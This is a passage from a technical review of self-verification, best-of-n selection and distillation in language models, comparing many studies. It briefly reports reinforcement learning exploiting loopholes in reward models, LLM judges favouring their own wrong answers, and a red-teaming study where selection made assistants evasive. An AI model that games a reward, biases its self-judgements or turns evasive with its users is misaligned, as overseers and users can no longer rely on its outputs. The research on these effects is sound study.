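Song and colleagues had enough computation for only one verdict per answer. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used far more computation for judging. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each promising solution 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The solution's score was the share of checks it passed.

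If the three best solutions scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared the leading solutions in pairs. For each pair, it identified where the two solutions diverged and judged which was right at each point. The program repeated every comparison 100 times and returned the solution that won the most pairings.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

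| Test | Questions | One sample | Majority vote of 200 | Repeated checks | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

These gains are much larger than those in the earlier studies. On MATH, at least one of the 200 solutions was right for 99% of the questions. A perfect judge would therefore have added 69 questions to the single-sample score, and the full method added 41. Increasing the majority vote to 1,000 solutions barely changed its results. But each figure comes from one run, and the difference on AIME is only four questions. The method also needed the comparisons on MATH, where repeated checks alone did slightly worse than the vote. The three best solutions there had an average score of nearly 90%, so the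 scores did little to distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues report that the method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores above those of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, on all four tests. This result depends on using o1-preview's published scores. When the researchers ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, above Gemini's 69%, and 26% on AIME, well below its published result.

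Repeated checks turn a weak preference into a clear one. Suppose a right solution passes each check 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. With one check each, and ties broken at random, the right solution wins 60% of the time. With 50 independent checks each, it wins about 98% of the time. More checks make the result worse if the wrong solution is more convincing. If the wrong solution passes 70% of the time and the right one still passes 60%, the right solution wins 45% of the time with one check each and about 15% with 50.

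One AIME problem, which asks how many triples of non-negative integers satisfy two equations, shows how this works on a large pool. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. The best wrong solution passed 76%, and none that answered 1 passed more than 36%. At these rates, a single check of each solution could have passed about 75 wrong solutions along with the correct one, so picking at random among those that passed would rarely have selected it.

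The wording of the check mattered too. In a separate test on 120 solutions to older AIME problems, the model rejected 7% of right solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones when the prompt asked for a rewrite. Without that request, these rates rose to 11% and 12%. The ratio t/f in the odds formula for a faulty judge was about 13 with the rewrite and 7 without it. The test covered only six problems, and the difference was smaller on MATH.

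### Why a larger pool can be easier to judge

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidate solutions up to 200, even though the judge had more wrong answers to reject. They kept the number of checks per solution fixed and looked only at questions where at least one candidate was right.

This measure gets harder to score well on as the pool grows, which makes the result more surprising. It includes only questions where at least one sample is right. Suppose 20% of solutions are right. With one sample, accuracy is 100%. With five samples, a random choice would be right on 30% of the included questions, and with 50 samples, on only 20%.

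The researchers attribute the rise to better solutions in larger pools. Some correct solutions skip a difficult step or contain a harmless error, and the judge may reject them. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution with clear and complete reasoning, which passes almost every check. In the theory of Yano and colleagues, best-of-n with many samples depends on the highest scores among correct and wrong answers. For Gemini on these tests, the highest-scoring correct solutions seem to have beaten the highest-scoring wrong ones more reliably as the pool grew.

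Zhao and colleagues left out questions that the majority vote already answered correctly, and those where 50 samples would almost certainly be all right or all wrong. The result therefore covers only problems where right answers are in the minority but not extremely rare. It comes from one model, and 200 samples correspond to at most 4.3 nats of divergence, so a decline could still appear with more samples.

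### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. A model can check a mathematical solution by repeating a calculation, but for most trivia questions it can only draw on the same memory again. This may also explain why Kadavath and colleagues could separate right trivia answers from wrong ones, while Song and colleagues gained almost nothing from filtering them. Kadavath and colleagues compared answers across easy and hard questions, whereas filtering requires the model to distinguish between answers to the same question.

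Model size explains some of the remaining variation. Llama 2 7B did not improve on GSM8K in the studies by Jiang and colleagues or Song and colleagues, but the 70B version gained 2.2 points in the Jiang study. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro, also benefited less from judging its own solutions. Flash beat its own majority vote by 12 questions on LiveBench Math and by none on LiveBench Reasoning, while Pro beat its own by 17 and 22.

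The format of the judgement probably matters too, but the evidence is less consistent. Llama 3 8B lost 3.6 points on GSM8K when it picked an answer from a list, and gained when Song and colleagues had it write a separate review of each answer. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring answers separately and saw little difference. Some of the contrast may arise because Song and colleagues chose their pass marks after seeing the results.

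The studies differ most in how much computation they used. Jiang and colleagues asked for one choice from a short list, and their moderate temperature kept the answers fairly similar. GPT-4-turbo was already right 93.6% of the time on GSM8K, so a perfect judge could have added only 6.4 points. On a problem like the AIME example, where one solution in 200 is right, four samples would include a right one 2% of the time, and 200 samples would include one 63% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains when they increased both the number of solutions and the number of checks.

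A single simple check can be very weak. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of right and wrong solutions from their experiments with Gemini and asked other models to pick the right one. GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked difficult cases by hand, and the models were judging another model's work, so the figures don't describe ordinary self-judgement, but they show why one verdict from a model of that period was often not enough.

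Better judgement was expensive because each check on an AIME problem produced about 13,000 tokens. Checking 200 solutions 50 times took about 130 million tokens, or roughly $650 per question at the prices of the time. A first round of ten checks per solution, which discarded weak candidates and limited duplicates, cut this to about $200. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge Pro's solutions reduced it to $12, but the model was then no longer judging its own work. With Flash as the judge, the system answered 456 of the 500 MATH questions correctly, four fewer than majority voting, which needs no judge.

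## Experiments on reasoning models checking their own work

Developers train reasoning models, often by reinforcement learning, to write long working before they answer. Many of the models recheck and correct steps as they go, so a separate check of the finished answer may find little left to reject. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models that judged their own answers and those of other models.

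Sixteen of the 37 models were base models. The other 21 had further training and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were smaller Qwen models that were trained on solutions by R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model. The researchers prompted every judge without training it for the task. Each judge read a problem and an answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The nine tests covered school and competition mathematics, 3-SAT, Sudoku, 4×4 matrix multiplication, common sense, and scientific and general knowledge.

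### Whose answers a judge improves

Verifier gain is the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, minus the generator's accuracy. It was largest when the answers came from a different model family, smaller when they came from another model in the verifier's family, and smallest when they came from the verifier itself. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers.

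Models that solved more problems judged answers more accurately overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family than weaker models did. They accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families. Post-training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and of Qwen3 models by 35.4%, and it made both better at judging other families' answers. But it also made them accept more of their own mistakes and gain less from self-verification.

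Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. When the two models came from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and gained less if the solutions were similar. The researchers found the same pattern across families when they instead measured the probability the judge would have given the generator's text. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

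Judges helped most on mathematics, 3-SAT and Sudoku, and less on questions that depend on knowledge. They also helped less on matrix multiplication, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, although multiplying both sides by a random vector takes less work than repeating the multiplication. A model that is only asked to check an answer may not use this method. Self-verification helped little on any of the tests.

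### How verifier gain averages over problems

The researchers calculate verifier gain by pooling all the answers to a test. As the earlier example showed, pooling gives a judge credit for recognising which problems are hard. It can also exaggerate the value of a judge that does help.

Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and on both problems the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If we pool equal numbers of answers to each problem, 75% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers, so the verifier gain is 25 percentage points. But accept-or-resample returns one answer to each problem. With enough attempts, that answer is right 96% of the time on the first problem and 25% on the second, an average of 61%, so the real gain is 11 points.

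Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the results of actual resampling. They took the three smallest post-trained models from each family and used all 12 as both generators and judges, giving 144 pairs. They ran accept-or-resample with up to ten attempts per problem, keeping the last attempt if the judge rejected them all. This procedure measures accuracy on one final answer per problem, so a judge's ability to tell which problems are hard can't inflate it.

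Verifier gain predicted the real gains better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts. The test supports using verifier gain to rank pairs. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size, and none of the 12 models had more than 14 billion parameters. Results for larger models depend only on the pooled calculation. Pooling usually makes a judge look better than it is, because judges tend to accept more answers to easy problems. Pooling therefore can't explain why self-verification gained so little, but it may have exaggerated the gains from judges in other families.

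### Strong models have fewer errors to remove

Selection improves accuracy less when the generator is better, even if the judge stays the same. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 27 percentage points for a generator that is right 40% of the time, but by only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

This matters for the comparison between families, because a strong model judging itself is judging a strong generator, while its result for other families is an average over many generators, some of them very weak. Some of the advantage of judging another family may therefore come from pairing strong judges with weak generators. A fairer comparison would keep the generator fixed and compare its verdicts on its own solutions with those of an equally capable model from another family. The similarity result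 has a related problem, since two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, which leaves few errors to remove.

The finding that stronger models accept a larger share of their own mistakes is harder to dismiss because that share doesn't depend on how many mistakes there are. However, a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for anyone to spot.

These results don't contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with the computation used in pretraining, because verifier gain is an absolute measure and the absolute gap did not grow in that way. Lu and colleagues also note that the earlier study covered only base models, mostly from older families. In their own study, the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did gain somewhat from self-verification.

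### Shared errors or checks already done

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gains. A judge may tend to accept reasoning that resembles its own, including the mistakes in it. Or a reasoning model may already have checked its work while writing, so a second check adds little.

To test the second explanation, the researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two families that checked their work unprompted, were also the two that gained almost nothing from self-verification.

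This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only four model families, which also differ in accuracy and training. A phrase such as "wait" doesn't show that the model checked anything or that the check caught a mistake. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also finds that reasoning models frequently recheck intermediate results, often when they already have enough evidence. A more direct test is to insert an error into a partial solution and see whether the model corrects it, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does.

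The two explanations can also both be true. In the earlier example, half of a model's errors came from a misconception and half from careless slips, and the model accepted 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second. If 40% of its answers are right and it accepts 90% of those, filtering raises its accuracy to 56%. Now suppose the model learns to correct all its slips while writing. Then 70% of its answers are right before filtering, and all the remaining errors come from the misconception. The model now accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike, so filtering doesn't improve its accuracy.

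The model judges each kind of answer as it did before, but it now accepts 90% of its own wrong answers, up from 47.5%. A judge from another model family that still accepted 90% of right answers, but only 30% of answers based on the misconception, would raise accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. This reproduces the main pattern that Lu and colleagues found, even though the model has no preference for its own text.

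Testing models with and without unprompted checking would help show why a separate check adds so little. Qwen3 models, for instance, can answer with their long reasoning switched off. If the gains are small because the model already checks its work while writing, a separate check should help much more when the model writes without doing so. The gain should stay near zero in both cases if it is enough that the model makes the same mistakes when checking as when answering. A second experiment would give the judge wrong answers to the same question from itself and from another model. If it accepted both equally often, that would suggest that who wrote them does not matter. Research on self-preference has come close to this second experiment.

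### Preference for one's own text

If a model scores its own text higher by a fixed amount, this doesn't change which answer wins in best-of-n, because every candidate gets the same bonus. In accept-or-resample, however, the bonus pushes more wrong answers over the threshold. The judges in Lu and colleagues' experiments gave yes-or-no verdicts, so such a bonus could have affected the results.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between two summaries without being told who wrote them. There was no answer key, but comparing the models' choices could still reveal bias. If one model prefers its own summaries to a rival's 70% of the time and the rival prefers its own 60% of the time, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one model must be favouring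 itself. The models' rates did add up to more than 100% in this way.

GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own text, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They also tested labelling each summary with its author and then swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

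A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to distinguish this from bias. When exactly one of two MATH solutions was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was the right one about 97% of the time. But when its own was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong answers than weaker ones, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

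A model that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong answer even when another model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They compared how strongly the judge preferred each one to a better answer. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments that they repeated.

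Some self-preference remained, especially in large Qwen models. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54% of its vote on average, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This figure comes from only 20 problems, but the excess was almost as large on 50 general-knowledge questions. Llama 3.1 8B showed no excess on MATH. Using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge gave similar but noisier results. The remaining self-preference therefore seems to involve more than a shared final answer, and could come from familiar wording or shared mistakes in the reasoning.

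More of the effect remained after the control on open-ended tasks than on mathematics and programming, which suggests style may play a role. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and post-training data as ways to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks. Having the model reason before its verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the harmful kind of self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the new control, got inconsistent results, and self-preference rose in Qwen models.

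A judge's scores can depend more on who it is told wrote a text than on who actually wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own texts an average score of 5.16 when the texts were labelled as their own and 4.60 when they were labelled as another author's. Other models' texts scored 5.09 when wrongly labelled as the judge's own and 4.52 when labelled correctly. Changing the label therefore moved scores by almost 0.6 points, while the real author made a difference of less than 0.1. A program that has a model judge its own answers should therefore not tell the model who wrote them. Lu and colleagues presented every answer as a student's work, so an explicit "self" label can't explain their results.

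### More answers or more checks

Even when self-verification helps, the same computation might do more good if the program spent it on extra answers and took a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. They measured the cost of S solutions with V written checks each as

S · (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 checks, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. At that budget the checks are useless, because there is only one solution to choose, while the vote can draw on 65.

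In each test, the same underlying model wrote and checked the solutions. The smaller Llama and Qwen models had been fine-tuned as judges on checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the correct solutions. Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged their own work with only a prompt. The table shows how much more computation checking needed than voting, both to match the vote's accuracy and to achieve the stated improvement.

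| Model | How it learned to judge | Test | To match the vote | To beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt only | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt only | GPQA science questions | Not stated | 256× | 2.5% |
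| QwQ-32B | Prompt only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The improvements are small and come from small tests. With 64 GPQA questions, a 2.5% improvement is fewer than two questions. Voting does better at low compute budgets and checking does better only at high ones, and this pattern is more convincing because it recurs across models. Checking looked more efficient in earlier work, which compared methods at the same number of solutions and ignored the compute used for the checks. Measured that way, the fine-tuned Llama judge matched voting with a quarter as many solutions.

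Voting stops improving once it has settled on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this happened at around 128 solutions. A good judge could still pick out a correct but less common solution, given enough solutions. If 5% of solutions are correct, a sample of 64 will include at least one correct solution 96% of the time. On the hardest MATH problems, the fine-tuned Llama judge improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

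For tasks with short final answers, it therefore makes sense to draw more answers until the vote stops improving, and only then add checks. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget covering both solutions and checks, the best number of solutions grew roughly as the 0.57th power of the budget and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39th. With ten times the budget, it would then be best to draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. These exponents come from the fine-tuned Llama judge. The study covers written checks, so it doesn't show whether a "yes" probability with no written reasoning, which takes much less compute, would beat the vote at a smaller budget.

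A difference in method may explain why QwQ-32B improved when Lu and colleagues found negligible gains for reasoning models. Lu and colleagues accepted an answer on a single verdict, whereas Singhi and colleagues averaged repeated checks of each answer and chose the one with the highest score. Averaging can turn a slight tendency to favour right answers into a reliable choice, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. Many verdicts from a reasoning model may therefore help even when a single verdict adds almost nothing.

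### Predicting the gain for another model

The models studied by Lu and colleagues and by Singhi and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. Developers of newer models need a way to estimate whether selection will help before running it in full. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (due to appear in conference proceedings), Zhang and Li (2027) try to predict the gain from selection using only the sampled answers. Their judge was a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the generators had 2 to 9 billion. For each version of a generator, writing the answers took 6 to 12 minutes on a graphics processor, and scoring them took about 30.

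The researchers drew 64 answers to each of 200 problems with known answers and summarised them with four statistics. Two describe how a model's final answers are distributed, one measures how much answer length varies, and the last measures how early a right answer appears. Across 56 versions of the generators, the predicted order of the gains had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real order, where 1 is a perfect match.

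Most of this accuracy may come from average entropy, which alone reached 0.889 on 50 of the versions, compared with 0.890 for the four statistics together. Entropy is zero when all of a model's samples give the same answer, and higher when they are spread more evenly over different answers. A model's single-sample accuracy was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.24.

The same reward model judged every generator, so differences in gain came mainly from the generators. If each model judged itself, the quality of the judge would vary too, and two models with equally varied answers could gain very different amounts. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives some idea of that variation. For several models, especially a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, asking the model to check its own answer helped predict whether the answer was right. On another task, the results were unstable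 across models and sometimes changed with the wording of the prompt. The paper suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning in its own answer but still miss a fluent answer that is false.

An earlier version of Zhang and Li's prediction method, which used 18 statistics, could not predict gains from majority vote at all. When the researchers fitted it only to mathematics and applied it to programming, the correlation was −0.56, so it tended to rank the models in the wrong order. This version had counted two programs as the same answer if they shared a function name and list of arguments, even when they behaved differently.

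## Comparisons with fine-tuning

Selection costs extra on every query, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model pays mostly once. Suppose that writing an answer costs one unit and checking it costs a quarter of a unit. Best-of-16 then costs 16 × 1.25 = 20 units per query, and a fine-tuned model that writes one answer costs 1. If fine-tuning costs 1.9 million units and reaches the same quality, it saves 19 units per query and pays for itself after 100,000 queries. In general,

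break-even number of queries = cost of fine-tuning / (n(1 + c) − 1),

where c is the cost of a check relative to an answer. Best-of-4 costs only 5 units per query, so the break-even point moves to 475,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day, fine-tuning would overtake best-of-16 after 100 days but best-of-4 only after about 16 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The cost of fine-tuning also includes making the training data. Selecting the best of 16 answers to 20,000 training prompts would cost 400,000 units before training began.

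### Delay, access and side effects

Best-of-n can process its candidates in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one. However, the user can't start reading until the program has chosen an output, whereas a fine-tuned model can show its first words immediately.

Selection only requires the ability to query a model, while fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a service that trains them. Fine-tuning can also need much more memory. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can involve four large networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original, a reward model, and a network that predicts future rewards.

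Selection is easier to adjust and undo than fine-tuning. A program can use 16 samples for a hard question and one for an easy one, or quickly switch to a better judge. After fine-tuning, a developer who has kept the old weights can return to them, but can't easily remove one unwanted effect of training and keep the rest.

Training on one task can also damage other abilities. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) warns that reinforcement learning may make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, or lead it to exploit loopholes in the reward model. Selection leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids the first risk but not the second.

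### Selection and reinforcement learning with the same judge

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used the same reward model to test both selection and further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through text commands, quoting passages, and writing a paragraph with references. Each model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. The reward model that selected among answers started as a copy of this imitating model and then learned from about 16,000 human comparisons.

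In 68% of comparisons, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to that same baseline only 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

With a perfect judge and no ties, best-of-64 would beat a fresh sample in 98.5% of comparisons. No judge could reach that figure here because labellers disagree with one another, but 68% was still a substantial gain. The researchers also used a second reward model to measure the effect of more training data. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, while a 68% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.75. If that trend continued, imitation alone would need nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations,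 to match best-of-64.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better. It used more computation per question, and over 64 attempts the model could visit many more websites before the reward model compared the results. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from best-of-n and from models trained by imitation, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Combining the two methods may have failed because both optimised the same flawed score and because reinforcement learning made the samples less varied.

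Tuning the imitating model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement-trained model. Without this tuning, the comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

A larger model can also improve answers, so selection wasn't always the best use of computation at query time. The researchers found that a moderate amount of selection was efficient for a given compute budget. They chose four samples for their 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion model, and 64 for the 175-billion model.

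Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared the two methods under attack. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Here 324 crowdworkers held almost 39,000 conversations with assistants of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and rated their own success from 0 to 4. They didn't know which of four versions they were attacking:

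- A plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt.
- The same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- A version that wrote 16 replies with the second model and kept the two that scored as least harmful.
- A version trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores.

The judge was a separately trained preference model the same size as the generator. It had learned which of two replies attackers considered less harmful and which replies people found more helpful.

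The version with selection was the hardest to attack by the attackers' own ratings. But by the preference model's scores, reinforcement-trained models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched the version with selection. The other three versions showed no clear improvement with size on these scores. The scores are weaker evidence than the attackers' ratings because the preference model also selected the replies in one version and supplied the training reward in another.

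Ganguli and colleagues noticed that the version with selection tended to stay harmless by being evasive, so being harder to attack did not necessarily make it a better assistant. Selection can easily increase evasiveness. If only one reply in ten is evasive, a set of 16 will contain at least one evasive reply 81% of the time, and a judge that rates evasion as safe can select it.

In both trials, the judge was trained mostly on the kind of answers it would later rank for selection. In the red-teaming study, its harmlessness data came from attacks on the model prompted with 14 examples, which also generated the candidates for selection. Reinforcement learning shifts the generator towards answers that may be unlike any in the judge's training data. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by collecting new comparisons during training, so these early results don't establish that selection would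 outperform a modern training procedure.

### A frozen model that judges its own text

RAIN comes closer to selection by a model's own judgement. Li and colleagues used neither training nor human labels. The program searches over short pieces of text and asks the frozen model whether each partial reply is harmful:

1. The model proposes several ways to continue the reply.
2. The program follows the most promising continuation and asks for a verdict: +1 for harmless and −1 for harmful.
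3. It updates the scores of the pieces that led there, returns to the starting point, and searches again.
4. After enough searches, it keeps the continuation it has visited most often and moves on.

At each branch, the program chooses the continuation with the highest value of

average verdict + c · p · √(visits to all options) / (1 + visits to this option),

where p is the model's probability for the continuation and c is 2 in the experiments. The second term directs the search to likely continuations that it has rarely tried. To offset a preference for option A or B, the program asks for each verdict with the labels in both orders. A small outside model measures the similarity between pieces of text, so that a verdict on one piece can also adjust the scores of similar ones.

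The table gives the share of replies to sensitive questions that GPT-4 graded as harmless. The last column shows how often the model's own verdicts on harmfulness agreed with GPT-4's.

| Generator and judge | Single reply | Own choice from 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

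For the larger models, RAIN took about four times as long as generating a single reply, while generating the 500 samples took 500 times as long. Ten human evaluators broadly confirmed GPT-4's grades for LLaMA-2 13B, marking 96.6% of RAIN's replies and 89.5% of ordinary replies as harmless. RAIN made small models slightly less helpful, but the loss shrank as model size increased.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result of 500 samples to the huge number of possible replies. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that is harmless 82% of the time will usually write many harmless replies among 500. The model's judgement may have been too coarse to pick out the best ones. A verdict averaged over two orders can only be −1, 0 or +1, so if the program used this score, many replies would have tied at the top. RAIN gets a finer score by combining many verdicts on related pieces of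 text.

The 81% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the test set had the same proportion of harmless replies as LLaMA 30B's ordinary output, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have been right 82% of the time.

Li and colleagues also compared RAIN on LLaMA 30B with RLHF and with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a reward model on a language model's judgements instead of people's. They describe RAIN's harmlessness as comparable to both, if not better. The comparison covers only one model and one set of questions, but it suggests that a model's own judgements can achieve some of what training does. Under the assumptions made earlier, a search that takes four units per query would break even with fine-tuning after about 633,000 queries. The researchers suggest moving this extra work into training by fine-tuning the model on replies that RAIN produces.

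### Sharpening: training a model to find what it already rates highly

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of training a model on its own answers. This training can't give the model new information, but some answers that the model rates highly may be hard to find by ordinary sampling. Sharpening means training the model to produce those answers directly. The model scores its own answers, and most of the theory uses the probability it assigns to a whole answer as the score.

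A small example shows why such answers can be hard to reach. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Three equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. The most likely complete answer therefore starts with B and has a probability of 40%, while each answer starting with A has 20%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. Best-of-4 with whole-answer probability as the score finds it 87% of the time. A model trained to imitate best-of-4 would produce it in a single sample 87% of the time, and greedy decoding from that model would always find it.

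Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has more than half the probability. Training therefore only has to raise it past 50%. How difficult this is depends on coverage, which they measure as

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely answer).

If that probability is 10% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 505, almost entirely because of the harder half.

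"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" analyses two ways to train. The first fine-tunes the model on the best of N answers to each prompt. To succeed on all but a share ε of prompts, it needs a total number of samples that grows roughly as C/ε², where C is larger when the original model is less likely to produce the best answers. In the worst case, no method that learns only by sampling from the original model and reading its probabilities can do much better if it draws the same number of samples for every prompt. Adapting the number to each prompt reduces the growth from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

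The second method is reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Its ideal result is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β),

where a smaller β concentrates the distribution more. With β = 1/3, the probabilities in the example are raised to the fourth power, and the answer starting with B goes from 40% to 84%. A version that compares pairs of answers from the original model has guarantees similar to those of the first method, but it also needs the best answer to be clearly more likely than the runner-up. If two answers are almost equally likely, their rewards are almost equal too, and training has little reason to separate them.

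Reinforcement learning has one theoretical advantage, which is that it can explore by sampling from the partly trained model to look for answers that the original almost never writes. Huang and colleagues prove that this exploration can remove the dependence on C when the possible models share enough structure for one answer to be informative about others. If they don't, the guarantee can be as weak as it is without exploration.

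The theory assumes that the fine-tuned network can represent the best-of-N distribution, which isn't guaranteed. It also covers only how to find highly rated answers, not whether they are right. In the researchers' experiments, selecting the most probable of 50 answers often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks, and fine-tuning on selected answers also helped. But in the TruthfulQA experiment by Ren and colleagues, selecting by the same kind of score yielded truthful answers less often than selecting by an explicit "yes" probability. Fine-tuning on answers selected by a poor score would also store the score's errors in the weights.

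### Distilling best-of-n

BOND applies the same idea to any judge, though Sessa and colleagues assume a reward model trained on human preferences. It trains a student to match the distribution of best-of-n answers by minimising

(1 − w) · KL(best-of-n, student) + w · KL(student, best-of-n).

In each term, the logarithms are averaged over the first distribution named. The first term is large if the student rarely generates answers that best-of-n often returns, so minimising it keeps the student's answers varied. In practice, minimising it means fine-tuning on selected answers. The second term is large if the student generates answers that best-of-n rarely returns. Minimising this term amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward based on an answer's quantile u among the original model's answers.

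The exact reward is ln u when no answers tie. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises this reward as much as moving it from the 10th to the top. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than ordinary rewards, which can grow without limit.

The experiment tested the objective on news summaries with n = 8, using a fine-tuned T5 (a Google language model) to generate them and a separate T5 reward model to score them. Training with w = 0.5 reduced both divergences, whereas training on either term alone left the other divergence higher. Using both terms also raised the average log quantile about as much as the second term alone and clearly more than the first.

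Training with a large n requires n samples per example and magnifies small errors in the estimated quantile. With n = 16, mistaking a quantile of 0.90 for 0.95 multiplies an answer's weight by 2.25. The researchers therefore repeatedly distil best-of-n with a small n. The best of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would reach best-of-1,024 with two samples per comparison. Real rounds are imperfect, and repeating them can lead to overoptimisation.

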